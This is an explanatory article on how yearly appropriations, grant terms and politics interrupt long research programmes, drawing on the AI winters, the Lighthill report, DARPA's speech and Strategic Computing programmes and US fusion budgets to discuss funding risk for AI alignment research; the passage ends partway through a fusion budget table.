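# Funding volatility and political cancellation of long research programmes, and what they imply for AI alignment research

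## Why long research programmes depend on their funders' patience

A long research programme is a connected body of work on one question or one instrument that takes many years, often decades, to finish. Examples include fusion energy, large particle accelerators and the attempt to build intelligent machines. Funders almost never pay for such work in advance. A legislature approves money for a year, a research council for four or five years, and a foundation often for two, so the programme continues only if its funding is repeatedly renewed. Many programmes therefore stop before anyone learns whether the idea behind them works. Their history is relevant to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, because the field is young, depends on a small number of donors, companies and governments, and includes some work that needs years.

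### Three forms of interruption

An interruption is any loss of funding that stops or breaks up a research programme before the researchers have answered its question. It takes three forms. Cancellation is a funder's decision to end a programme. In January 2026, for example, the US Congress ended Mars Sample Return, NASA's plan to bring home the rocks that its Perseverance rover had collected (Live Science, *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*). Underfunding continues a programme on much less money than its plan requires, which is the usual complaint about American fusion budgets. Redirection keeps the people or the budget but changes the goal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, did this in August 2025, when its director announced new research priorities and the agency then changed how it picks grants to fit them.

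The same funding change can be a redirection for an agency and a cancellation for a scientist. NIH spent its whole budget in 2025, but the government terminated some scientists' grants that year.

### Who decides, and for how long

In the United States an appropriation, the legal authority for an agency to commit money, lasts one fiscal year unless the act expressly provides otherwise. Aherne (2024), in *Appropriations Duration of Availability*, describes two exceptions: multi-year money, and "no-year" money, which stays available until the agency has spent it. Congress often uses them for long construction projects. But it usually still votes on those accounts every year, so a five-year appropriation gives an agency five years to commit this year's sum and no claim on next year's. Congress has followed this yearly cycle since 1789, although the Constitution does not require it, according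 to *The Appropriations Process* by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm.

Large projects therefore start with much of their funding not yet approved. *Budget Issues*, a 2001 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined civilian projects that Congress was funding in instalments or that involved high technology. It put their total cost at $154.7 billion, of which Congress had provided $78.5 billion. According to a later GAO review, the National Science Foundation now considers the stability of yearly appropriations when it chooses which large facilities to build.

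The 2026 US budget shows how far politics can swing in a single year. The White House requested less research money for four of the five main research agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. It requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes. Congress voted $7.25 billion, only about 1% less than before, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The scientists kept nearly all their funding, but for months they had to plan for a budget that might be little more than half the size.

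A research council puts scientists between the politicians and the project. At NIH, outside researchers score each application on its merit, an advisory council weighs the scores against the agency's priorities, and the director of the relevant institute decides. The grant typically runs for four or five years. Until 2025, though, NIH paid most grants in twelve-month steps, with "no legal obligation" to pay for the next one, as the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) points out. For a long time this hardly mattered. A Supreme Court justice, Ketanji Brown Jackson, counted fewer than six grants that NIH had terminated midstream between 2012 and January 20, 2025. By April 10, 2026 the count since then stood at 1,392, with $539 million unspent. (Many grants that the administration had terminated or paused later resumed.)

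NIH has also started to pay more of its grants in full at the outset. This spares grantees the yearly renewal, but it takes several years' money out of one year's budget. The share of applications that succeeded fell from 19% to 13% while total funding stayed about level. Applications rose by 13% in the same year, but that alone would have lowered the rate only to about 17%. Congress has since capped the practice. With a fixed budget, longer commitments to some researchers mean fewer grants for the rest, at least in the first years.

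A council's commitment also covers only the grants it has already made. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads an alignment research fund called *The Alignment Project*, which awarded over £27 million in its first round. The institute told researchers in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but it says on the fund's main page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

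Philanthropists can move much faster, because fewer people have to agree. At Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, a typical grant for AI safety now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant that the organisation approved twelve days after the first conversation. The same post reports commitments of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

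A grant of two or three years is fairly long by foundation standards. In *Flexible, Reliable Funding*, a 2025 survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, 87% of grantmakers reported giving at least some multi-year grants, but the median grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which the survey cites as a good example, lasts two years. In an older dataset from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, about half of all foundation grants covered a single year. Some funders are patient without making long commitments. One foundation told Candid, for *Where do foundations stand on multiyear funding*, that it guarantees no grant from year to year but has funded most of its grantees for over 20 years. Such grantees keep receiving money, but they have no commitment to show a researcher deciding whether to take a five-year job.

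Companies pay for most American research and development. In 2024 they funded $592 billion of an estimated $792 billion, in 2017 dollars, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, by the US government's science statistics office, NCSES. A company's own research team generally has no grant or fixed term, and management can change its budget at any time. The Association of American Universities, whose members rely partly on federal grants and so have an interest in the matter, argues that market incentives push private money towards applied work, where the path to a return is clearer. Basic research made up 15% of the national total in 2023, which is consistent with that argument.

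Companies are not necessarily the first funders to cut research. In the 2009 recession, only a third of the executives who answered McKinsey's survey *R&D in the downturn* (2009) reported cuts to their research budgets, while nearly three-quarters of companies were cutting operating costs. Firms that tried to save on research most often delayed spending on projects. Long-term work inside a company may therefore depend less on the size of the research budget than on which projects management delays.

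### Reasons inside and outside a programme

Funders may interrupt a programme because it costs more than estimated, fails to produce promised results, or gets a bad review, as British AI research did from the Lighthill report of 1973. They may also interrupt it for reasons that have little to do with the research, such as a government deficit, an election, a fall in a donor's fortune, or a scandal that makes a funder or grantee embarrassing to be associated with.

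Elections are the best documented of these. Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated, contrary to the common belief that agencies never die, and that political turnover was among the main causes. Research agencies have been closed too. In 1994 Republicans campaigned on closing three science agencies of the Interior Department, and in 1995, with a new majority in Congress, they eliminated one of them, the Bureau of Mines. In AI safety, donors' losses have become a worry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the field's money comes from people whose wealth would shrink if AI companies lost their value.

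The two sorts of reason are easy to define but hard to separate in practice. NIH's conditions for continuing a grant combine both: satisfactory progress (the only one up to the scientist), the availability of funds, and "the continued best interests of the Federal government".

Mars Sample Return shows the difficulty. The programme had suffered repeated delays and a rising price, but the White House had also asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by 24% and cancel the mission, as the space journalist Leonard David reported. The White House wanted to cancel many other missions too, including the Juno probe at Jupiter, New Horizons in the outer solar system and DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus. Congress funded all three anyway but let the Mars mission go, which suggests that cost weighed heavily. Still, Congress might have funded the Mars mission for another year, despite its cost, if the White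 House had not proposed cancelling it.

Most cases offer no such comparison. Outside reasons for cancellation can also produce inside ones. If a funder pays a programme less than its plan requires, the programme misses its dates, staff and buildings cost money for longer, and the final price goes up. A reviewer who arrives five years later finds a late and expensive project, and has good grounds for recommending its end. Funders also choose which reason to give in public, and poor performance is easier to announce than a shortage of money. People still disagree about whether inside or outside reasons ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 amid both rising costs and alarm about the deficit.

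### How yearly risks add up

Suppose a programme faces the same chance *h* of termination every year. It survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *n* years in a row with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance that somebody terminates it within *n* years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If a programme has a 5% chance of being cancelled each year, its chance of being cancelled is about 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. From the fourteenth year on, it is more likely to have been cancelled than to still be running.

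| Yearly chance of termination | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

These rates are illustrative, but working backwards from Lewis's data on agencies gives a rough sense of scale. If all the agencies had existed for the full 51 years, a loss of 62% would imply a constant risk of about 1.9% a year. Most were younger, so the true average must have been higher. This estimate is for agencies rather than research programmes, and a programme can end while its agency survives.

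The formula assumes a constant rate and independent years, and neither assumption holds very well. In the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), politicians terminate an agency only after they have learned something about it, so the risk starts low, climbs, and later falls, rather than falling steadily with age as the older view held. The NIH figures depart even further from a constant rate, with fewer than six terminations in thirteen years and then well over a thousand in about fifteen months. An estimate of *h* from the record up to 2024 would have been near zero.

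Programmes also differ in their risk of termination. Suppose half of them run a risk of 1% a year and half a risk of 9%. The average is still 5%, but after twenty years funders will have terminated about 52% of them instead of 64%, because the high-risk programmes tend to end early and leave mostly low-risk ones. Concentrating the risk in certain years makes less difference over a long period. If a programme is safe except for a 20% risk in the year after each presidential election, its chance of termination over twenty years is 67%. Over ten years it is 36% or 49%, depending on whether the decade includes two such years or three.

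The length of a funder's commitment also affects the risk of termination. Over ten years, a programme that needs a vote every year faces ten decisions, while one on three-year grants faces three. If each decision carries a 5% risk of termination, the total risk is 40% for the first programme and 14% for the second. The 14% is probably too low, since a funder who reviews a programme only every third year has three years' worth of reasons to stop. The formula also counts only terminations, so a programme that continues on half its budget or changes its goal counts as a survivor.

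### What alignment research is

According to the UK AI Security Institute, alignment research has two main aims, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and to design systems that don't attempt them. AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits all do this work, and people from each were among the more than 100 contributors to Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Research agendas, which are connected lines of work with their own method and goal, differ greatly in how long they take. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes a "pragmatic" approach that applies light tools to immediate safety problems and can produce a useful monitor quickly. The older ambition of reverse-engineering a model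 completely needs much more progress before it becomes useful. Mathematical theory is slow for a similar reason, because an unfinished proof offers no protection. Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, hopes to speed up this theory by having AI systems do part of it, and $52 million of its money depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

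Gavin Leech, in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), found that the field's live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Some of that was surely researchers dropping ideas they no longer believed in, rather than losing their funding. Patience has still been worthwhile. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project, and according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the resulting training programme, MATS, has become one of its most important grantees. The funder now thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. If so, an alignment agenda that loses two years to a funding gap may not have time to make them up.

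## Cutbacks to AI research, 1966–1993

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began with very little money. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers had coined the term in their proposal. From 1962 the main sponsor was the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s). According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, ARPA's money turned a handful of small projects into a large field. Most of it went to MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. At MIT, AI received about a third of a computing project's $2.3 million yearly budget, and this money came "with few specific objectives".

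Histories of the following decades usually describe two AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest in AI research. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates them to 1974–80 and 1987–93. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first but accepts the second. He agrees that the field was unusually exposed to funding cuts. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, they needed very expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that a company would want to buy. In the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

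### Machine translation, 1966

Machine translation was the first area to lose its American funding. The armed forces had supported it generously. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review the results, and its 1966 report was damning. Haigh writes that American funding then dried up. The field had no large customers outside government to keep the work going.

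The reviewers at least knew the subject. John Pierce, the chairman, was a research director at Bell Laboratories, which had worked on speech and language for decades. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who would himself suffer from a very different kind of review, later wrote that specialists could trust that the committee had not decided lightly, whether or not it was right.

### The Lighthill report

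Michie ran Britain's leading AI centre, the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, founded in 1966 with the help of a large grant from the Science Research Council. The council was the main funder of British university science, and by the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes how the Edinburgh department was also quarrelling over administrative duties and access to its machines.

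Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to James Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI. He had some experience of reviewing expensive research, having co-written a minority report in 1966 for a panel on the Culham Laboratory, the centre of British fusion research. He spent 39 working days on the AI survey, charged £491.40, and finished it in July 1972. The council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

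The official reason for the commission, which Lighthill gave in his introduction, was that the council already had plenty of specialist advice and its chairman wanted an independent outsider's view to help other lay members weigh it. The archives show that Lighthill was less independent than this implies. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave him "a preliminary steer". Haigh goes further and says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar adds a second explanation, that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. If the council wanted a sceptical report, it could therefore have got one from him with very little steering.

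Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, also complained about the procedure. The council's own computing committee had marked machine intelligence for more support in a June 1972 review. Flowers had commissioned Lighthill personally, and the full council never formally considered Lighthill's report, but it prevailed over the committee's review. Michie was not a neutral witness, since he had lost more than anyone from this, but Lighthill also wrote that the chairman had decided to commission him.

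Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories, A, B and C. Category A was advanced automation, programs that replace people at a particular job such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and the mind, so that psychologists and biologists could compare the models with experiments. The B in category B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" between A and C. It covered machines and programs that imitate a human ability, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job.

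He thought that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, though much smaller ones than researchers had promised. But automation had more in common with control engineering, and brain modelling with psychology, than either had with the other. Only the bridge category made AI a single field, and there he found the results so discouraging that he doubted whether the field made sense as a unit. He expected it to split up over the next 25 years. The published version contains no costed recommendations, and he left out his specific comments on British groups. (There is an irony here, which Agar points out. Michie had drawn nearly the same map of the subject in a report to the council in 1964, with automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell and a bridge between them.)

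Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. This is the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. Many AI programs of the time worked in a simulated world of toy blocks on a table, which illustrates the problem. If the order of blocks within a stack matters but the stack's position on the table does not, three different blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with all three directly on the table, six with one block on top of another, and six with all three in a tower. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have about 59 million, and twenty have about 3.3 × 10^20.

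A computer that checks a million arrangements a second can check every arrangement of ten blocks in a minute, but it needs about ten million years for twenty blocks. A computer a thousand times faster would manage only twelve blocks in a minute, so better hardware alone does not solve the problem. Programmers instead used heuristics, which are rules that let a program skip most of the possibilities, such as never taking apart a tower that is already correct. Lighthill objected that the useful rules came from people who already knew the particular problem well. A program for inferring chemical structures succeeded because chemists had built their knowledge into it, and its success did little to help anyone build a machine with general intelligence. That goal seemed to him "as remote as ever".

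Lighthill knew of one apparent exception, a program that Terry Winograd of MIT had written in 1971. It held a conversation in English about a table of simulated blocks and carried out instructions to move them. Lighthill praised it at length, but noted that a large computer was only just sufficient for slow conversation about this tiny world. He predicted that the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending it to a much bigger one. Winograd later said that he had scripted the famous dialogue carefully and that the program had never been robust.

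### The replies

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in 1974 with *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, which argued that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific aim, to study information and problem solving independently of any application or any brain. Chess, for example, requires a player to look ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the same point in a reply that the council printed beside the report. He proposed that the letter B should stand for basic research, because he thought the other two categories could not flourish without it.

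McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a way to reduce it. He granted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. Lighthill had also pointed out that ordinary control engineering could already land an airliner better than a pilot. McCarthy answered that this worked because the aircraft had radio beacons and a clear, straight runway, and that a machine would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight and notice the cows on it.

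McCarthy wrote that too many researchers in his own field got a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. He judged AI only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical ones.

Other British scientists sided with Lighthill, so the council was not overruling a united profession. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department, thought AI's main value lay in explaining human thought, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for that work.

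Lighthill's forecast covered 25 years, and he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation in continuous speech. Both were specialised systems of the sort he thought possible, and no general-purpose intelligence existed. But he had also called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and Dragon's product grew out of research that had begun in 1971.

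### What Britain cut

The first project to end was FREDDY, the robot project at Edinburgh. Michie dates its end to February 1973, two months before the publication date he gives for Lighthill's report. He describes a mass exodus afterwards, in which trained researchers lost their jobs and facilities, most found places abroad, and the most gifted were the most likely to leave. Bushell agrees that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. An introduction to the online edition of the report says that British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, but that research continued.

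The sums are much harder to establish than the dates, because the evidence is mainly recollections and letters by people with opposite interests. In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill argued that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university could reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But a month earlier, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the centre was short of both.

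Sussex fared better. Longuet-Higgins resigned from Edinburgh and moved there in 1974, where he did influential work on computer vision. Britain therefore mainly cut robotics and general AI research at one university. Work that researchers could present as psychology, logic or automation had a better chance of surviving. It is hard to tell whether the council acted for scientific or other reasons, as is often the case when research is interrupted. Lighthill's doubts about the results were serious and partly right, but the council also faced a large bill for computers and infighting in the Edinburgh department.

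### DARPA asks for results, 1969–1980

In the United States the pressure began earlier and had little to do with whether AI was working. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in the yearly defence authorisation act. It limited the Department of Defense to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Haigh dates a similar restriction, explicitly on ARPA, to 1973. The amendment's supporters worried that the military had too much influence over university science. The department moved several basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and ARPA's managers now had to justify AI by its immediate military value.

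ARPA was becoming more formal anyway. Lawrence Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, gave AI a separate budget line with subprogrammes. This made AI visible to people in the Pentagon and Congress who might object to paying for it. Researchers felt constrained, but the National Research Council found that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The main change was that the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results.

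After the Lighthill report, the Department of Defense set up its own panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the panel raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, which had specialised in robotics and was home to the well-known mobile robot Shakey, more than it hurt big university laboratories. When the robot money ran out, Peter Hart, a scientist at SRI, turned to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. How much of this was due to Lighthill is uncertain. The sociologist James Fleck credited the report with sharpening the focus of AI research, while Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, insisted that "it didn't affect this country".

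DARPA's speech programme is the clearest American case of an interruption in these years, and has the best figures. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to building a computer that could understand continuous speech, and he intended to follow it with another five-year project. Another committee under Pierce had advised against it, and by Roberts's account Pierce considered the task impossible. Roberts wanted a system to understand 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisory board persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

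By 1976 Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system had come closest to these targets and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, who had earlier run ARPA's computing office and had sat on the advisory board, thought the project had met its main objectives but that this "wasn't enough to save it".

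DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, after a gap of about eight years, and its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand. The agency then held yearly evaluations, which spread good techniques quickly. Critics thought the evaluations also narrowed the range of methods researchers would try.

There is no good yearly series on AI research funding across the United States in the 1970s. The federal figures in the National Research Council's history start in 1984, when the next boom was well under way.

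### The second boom

The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems. To build one, a specially trained engineer interviewed a human expert, wrote down the expert's knowledge as rules, and corrected the rules until the program gave good answers. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the main promoter of the idea, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement. The most famous commercial example, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out the configuration of computers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

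Governments spent much of the public money because they feared foreign competition. Japan had started a Fifth Generation Project to build a new kind of computer, and part of the project aimed to let people use ordinary language with it. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television and motorcycles, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes this campaign as hugely successful. Europe set up a joint programme, ESPRIT, and Britain launched the Alvey programme.

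Alvey restored substantial support for British AI under another name. In September 1982 the renamed research council held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", whose findings became part of Alvey. Michie believed that officials chose this phrase to avoid "artificial intelligence", a term Lighthill had discredited. The new label was broad enough to cover logic programming and planning. Machine learning, in which a program improves with experience, fitted much less well, and Michie thought it had to rely on private and commercial support to survive.

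DARPA announced its own Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and committed $1 billion over a planned ten years. It promised Congress three applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a vehicle that drove itself, and a system for managing naval air battles. About 60% of the money was to go to industry. Unlike the Apollo programme, which applied mostly established science, Strategic Computing needed fundamental advances to meet its goals. The National Research Council gives these yearly federal totals for AI research, in millions of dollars:

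| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | DARPA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 73% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 71% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 71% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 70% |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 68% |

The national total grew by 49% in 1985 and 60% in 1986, then by 2% in 1987 and 7% in 1988. Strategic Computing's contribution to AI, calculated by subtracting the figures that exclude it, fell from $116 million in 1986 to $92 million in 1987 and recovered to $115 million in 1988. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, although civilian agencies made up the difference. A laboratory on a DARPA basic research contract could therefore have lost funding that year while the national total reached a record.

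### The collapse of the late 1980s

At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, every start-up had closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought this outcome unlikely, but Haigh considers it a good description of what happened by the end of the decade.

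At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle, the programme's flagship. Speech recognition had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. DARPA did not formally announce the end of Strategic Computing. The agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002, quoted in Haigh) and turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. The main loss again came from redirecting funds, this time away from AI altogether. Between 1991 and 1996 the DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

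The commercial market collapsed at about the same time. Several companies, including two spun out of MIT, sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and other makers soon became good enough to replace them. The rules in expert systems needed constant maintenance, and a small change in practice could make them useless. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, particularly when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

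Private investment was tied to government funding, although it had looked like an independent source of support. Strategic Computing had attracted much of the venture capital, and the Lisp-machine makers depended on a market closely tied to the programme. This is an example of correlated funding, in which money from several sources tends to rise and fall together. Government budget cuts were only part of the cause of the collapse, however, because Sun's workstations would have undercut the Lisp machines anyway.

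Haigh's comparison with databases also suggests that the product was at fault. Relational databases came out of university and company laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold them in much the same way. They thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies. A general shortage of money for new software would have hurt them too.

### Was there a first winter?

Haigh argues, mostly from membership and attendance figures, that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society (the ACM), had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Membership then grew about 23% a year, reaching 3,500 by mid-1978, after the supposed worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977.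 Haigh also searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, but they are weaker evidence about funding. Anyone interested could join SIGART, including students and programmers who never had a research grant, so membership could grow while professional researchers were losing their jobs. SIGART was also part of an American society, so its membership is a poor guide to what happened in Edinburgh. Haigh recognises part of this, suggesting that any slowdown at DARPA hurt most at the few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

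The American funding record supports him more than one might expect. DARPA ended the speech programme and reduced robotics, but support for the three big university laboratories held up fairly well. That judgement comes from a history based largely on published accounts and interviews, and without yearly totals nobody can rule out a moderate decline. In Britain, the loss of projects and people at Edinburgh is well attested, even without a budget series. The evidence seems to fit a severe cut in Britain and a redirection of funding in the United States, while the field itself grew.

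The evidence of decline is broader for the late 1980s. The expert-system market shrank, DARPA changed its priorities, and by 2010 mentions of AI in books had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. But if researchers renamed their projects, as McDermott had predicted, counting mentions of "artificial intelligence" will exaggerate the decline in research. Yearly US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though looser patent rules account for some of that increase. In South Korea, AI funding and publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Even in the United States, federal funding was still rising in 1988, a year after the second winter is supposed to have begun.

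### The research that survived

Speech recognition survived because companies took it over. James and Janet Baker had worked on it at Carnegie Mellon under the DARPA programme, using a purely statistical method far from the mainstream of AI there. In 1975, as the programme was ending, they moved to IBM, one of the few places still working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, simpler products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. By the time of their 1997 dictation program, which had a vocabulary of 23,000 words, the work had taken more than 20 years and had lost its sponsor more than once.

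DARPA kept funding other AI research. Fikes and Garvey review several decades of work on planning and knowledge representation, and count the agency's continued funding among the reasons that work progressed. Some of it had started with Shakey, and SRI's planning methods outlasted the robot. In 1990 and 1991 the US military used an AI system, DART, to plan the movement of troops and supplies to the Gulf War. A former director of DARPA reportedly said that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. DARPA had also funded work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, which later progress built on even though the agency had dropped its own vehicle.

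Neural networks, which learn from examples and are loosely modelled on the brain, had nearly vanished from American AI textbooks by the early 1980s. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. Researchers revived them during that decade, mostly under the names machine learning and pattern recognition, and they brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s. Neither the sponsors nor the critics of the expert-system boom had identified them as promising, and a funder who backed only the approach that looked most promising in 1983 would have missed them.

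Longuet-Higgins had a form of support that was rare in this period, a Royal Society research professorship that he held from 1968 until he retired in 1988. When his position at Edinburgh became uncomfortable, he was able to take the professorship to Sussex, where he worked for another fourteen years.

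## Fusion research and its changing budgets, 1951–2026

Congress has funded American fusion research since 1951, through two changes of agency, and has never cancelled it as a whole. For most of that time, however, it has provided far less money than the programme's plans required. The government also gave up several large machines, including one that was complete and one that was still producing new results, and in the 1990s Congress changed the programme's purpose. Fusion has a full set of yearly budgets, unlike American AI research in the 1970s, so claims about its cuts are easier to check.

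### The gain a reactor needs

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. It has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it must not touch the reactor walls. Most researchers hold it in place with magnetic fields. Their leading design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed.

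Physicists measure progress by the gain, *Q*:

*Q* = fusion power produced ÷ power used to heat the plasma

At *Q* = 1, or breakeven, the plasma produces as much power as the heating systems put in. A power plant needs a much higher *Q*. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating systems waste half the electricity they draw, so each megawatt of heating uses two megawatts of electricity. At *Q* = 1 the plant generates only 0.8 megawatts of electricity for each megawatt of heating. It needs *Q* = 4 just to run its own heating, and even at *Q* = 10 the heating uses 45% of its output. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress, puts the requirement for a working reactor above 10. The best tokamaks had by then reached about 0.6.

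The most direct way to raise *Q* is to build a larger machine. Doubling every dimension of a plasma gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which heat escapes, and the heat also has further to travel. Stronger magnets help too, and some private companies are relying on them to keep their machines small. A larger machine also lets physicists study how the plasma heats itself. About a fifth of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion stays in the plasma as heat, so at *Q* = 5 the fuel heats itself as much as the outside systems do. Physicists cannot fully study this effect in a machine that reaches only *Q* = 0.6.

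Each stage of fusion development costs more than the last. Rowberg quotes estimates from a 1999 advisory panel: less than $10 million to explore a new concept, $10–100 million to prove its principle, $100–500 million to extend its performance, and $0.5–3 billion for a development machine, which then costs $50–300 million a year to run. A demonstration power plant comes after these stages. A fusion programme on a flat budget can continue more or less indefinitely at the early stages, but to move on to the next stage it needs more money or has to close much of its other work.

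### Growth up to 1977

The following figures come from Rowberg's funding table for magnetic fusion. The years are fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2000 dollars ($ million) | Share of the 1977 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 23 | 144 | 18% |
| 1972 | 33 | 126 | 15% |
| 1977 | 312 | 815 | 100% |
| 1982 | 456 | 787 | 96% |
| 1985 | 440 | 666 | 82% |
| 1988 | 335 | 464 | 57% |
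| 1995 | 373 | 411 | 50% |
| 1996 | 244 | 263 | 32% |
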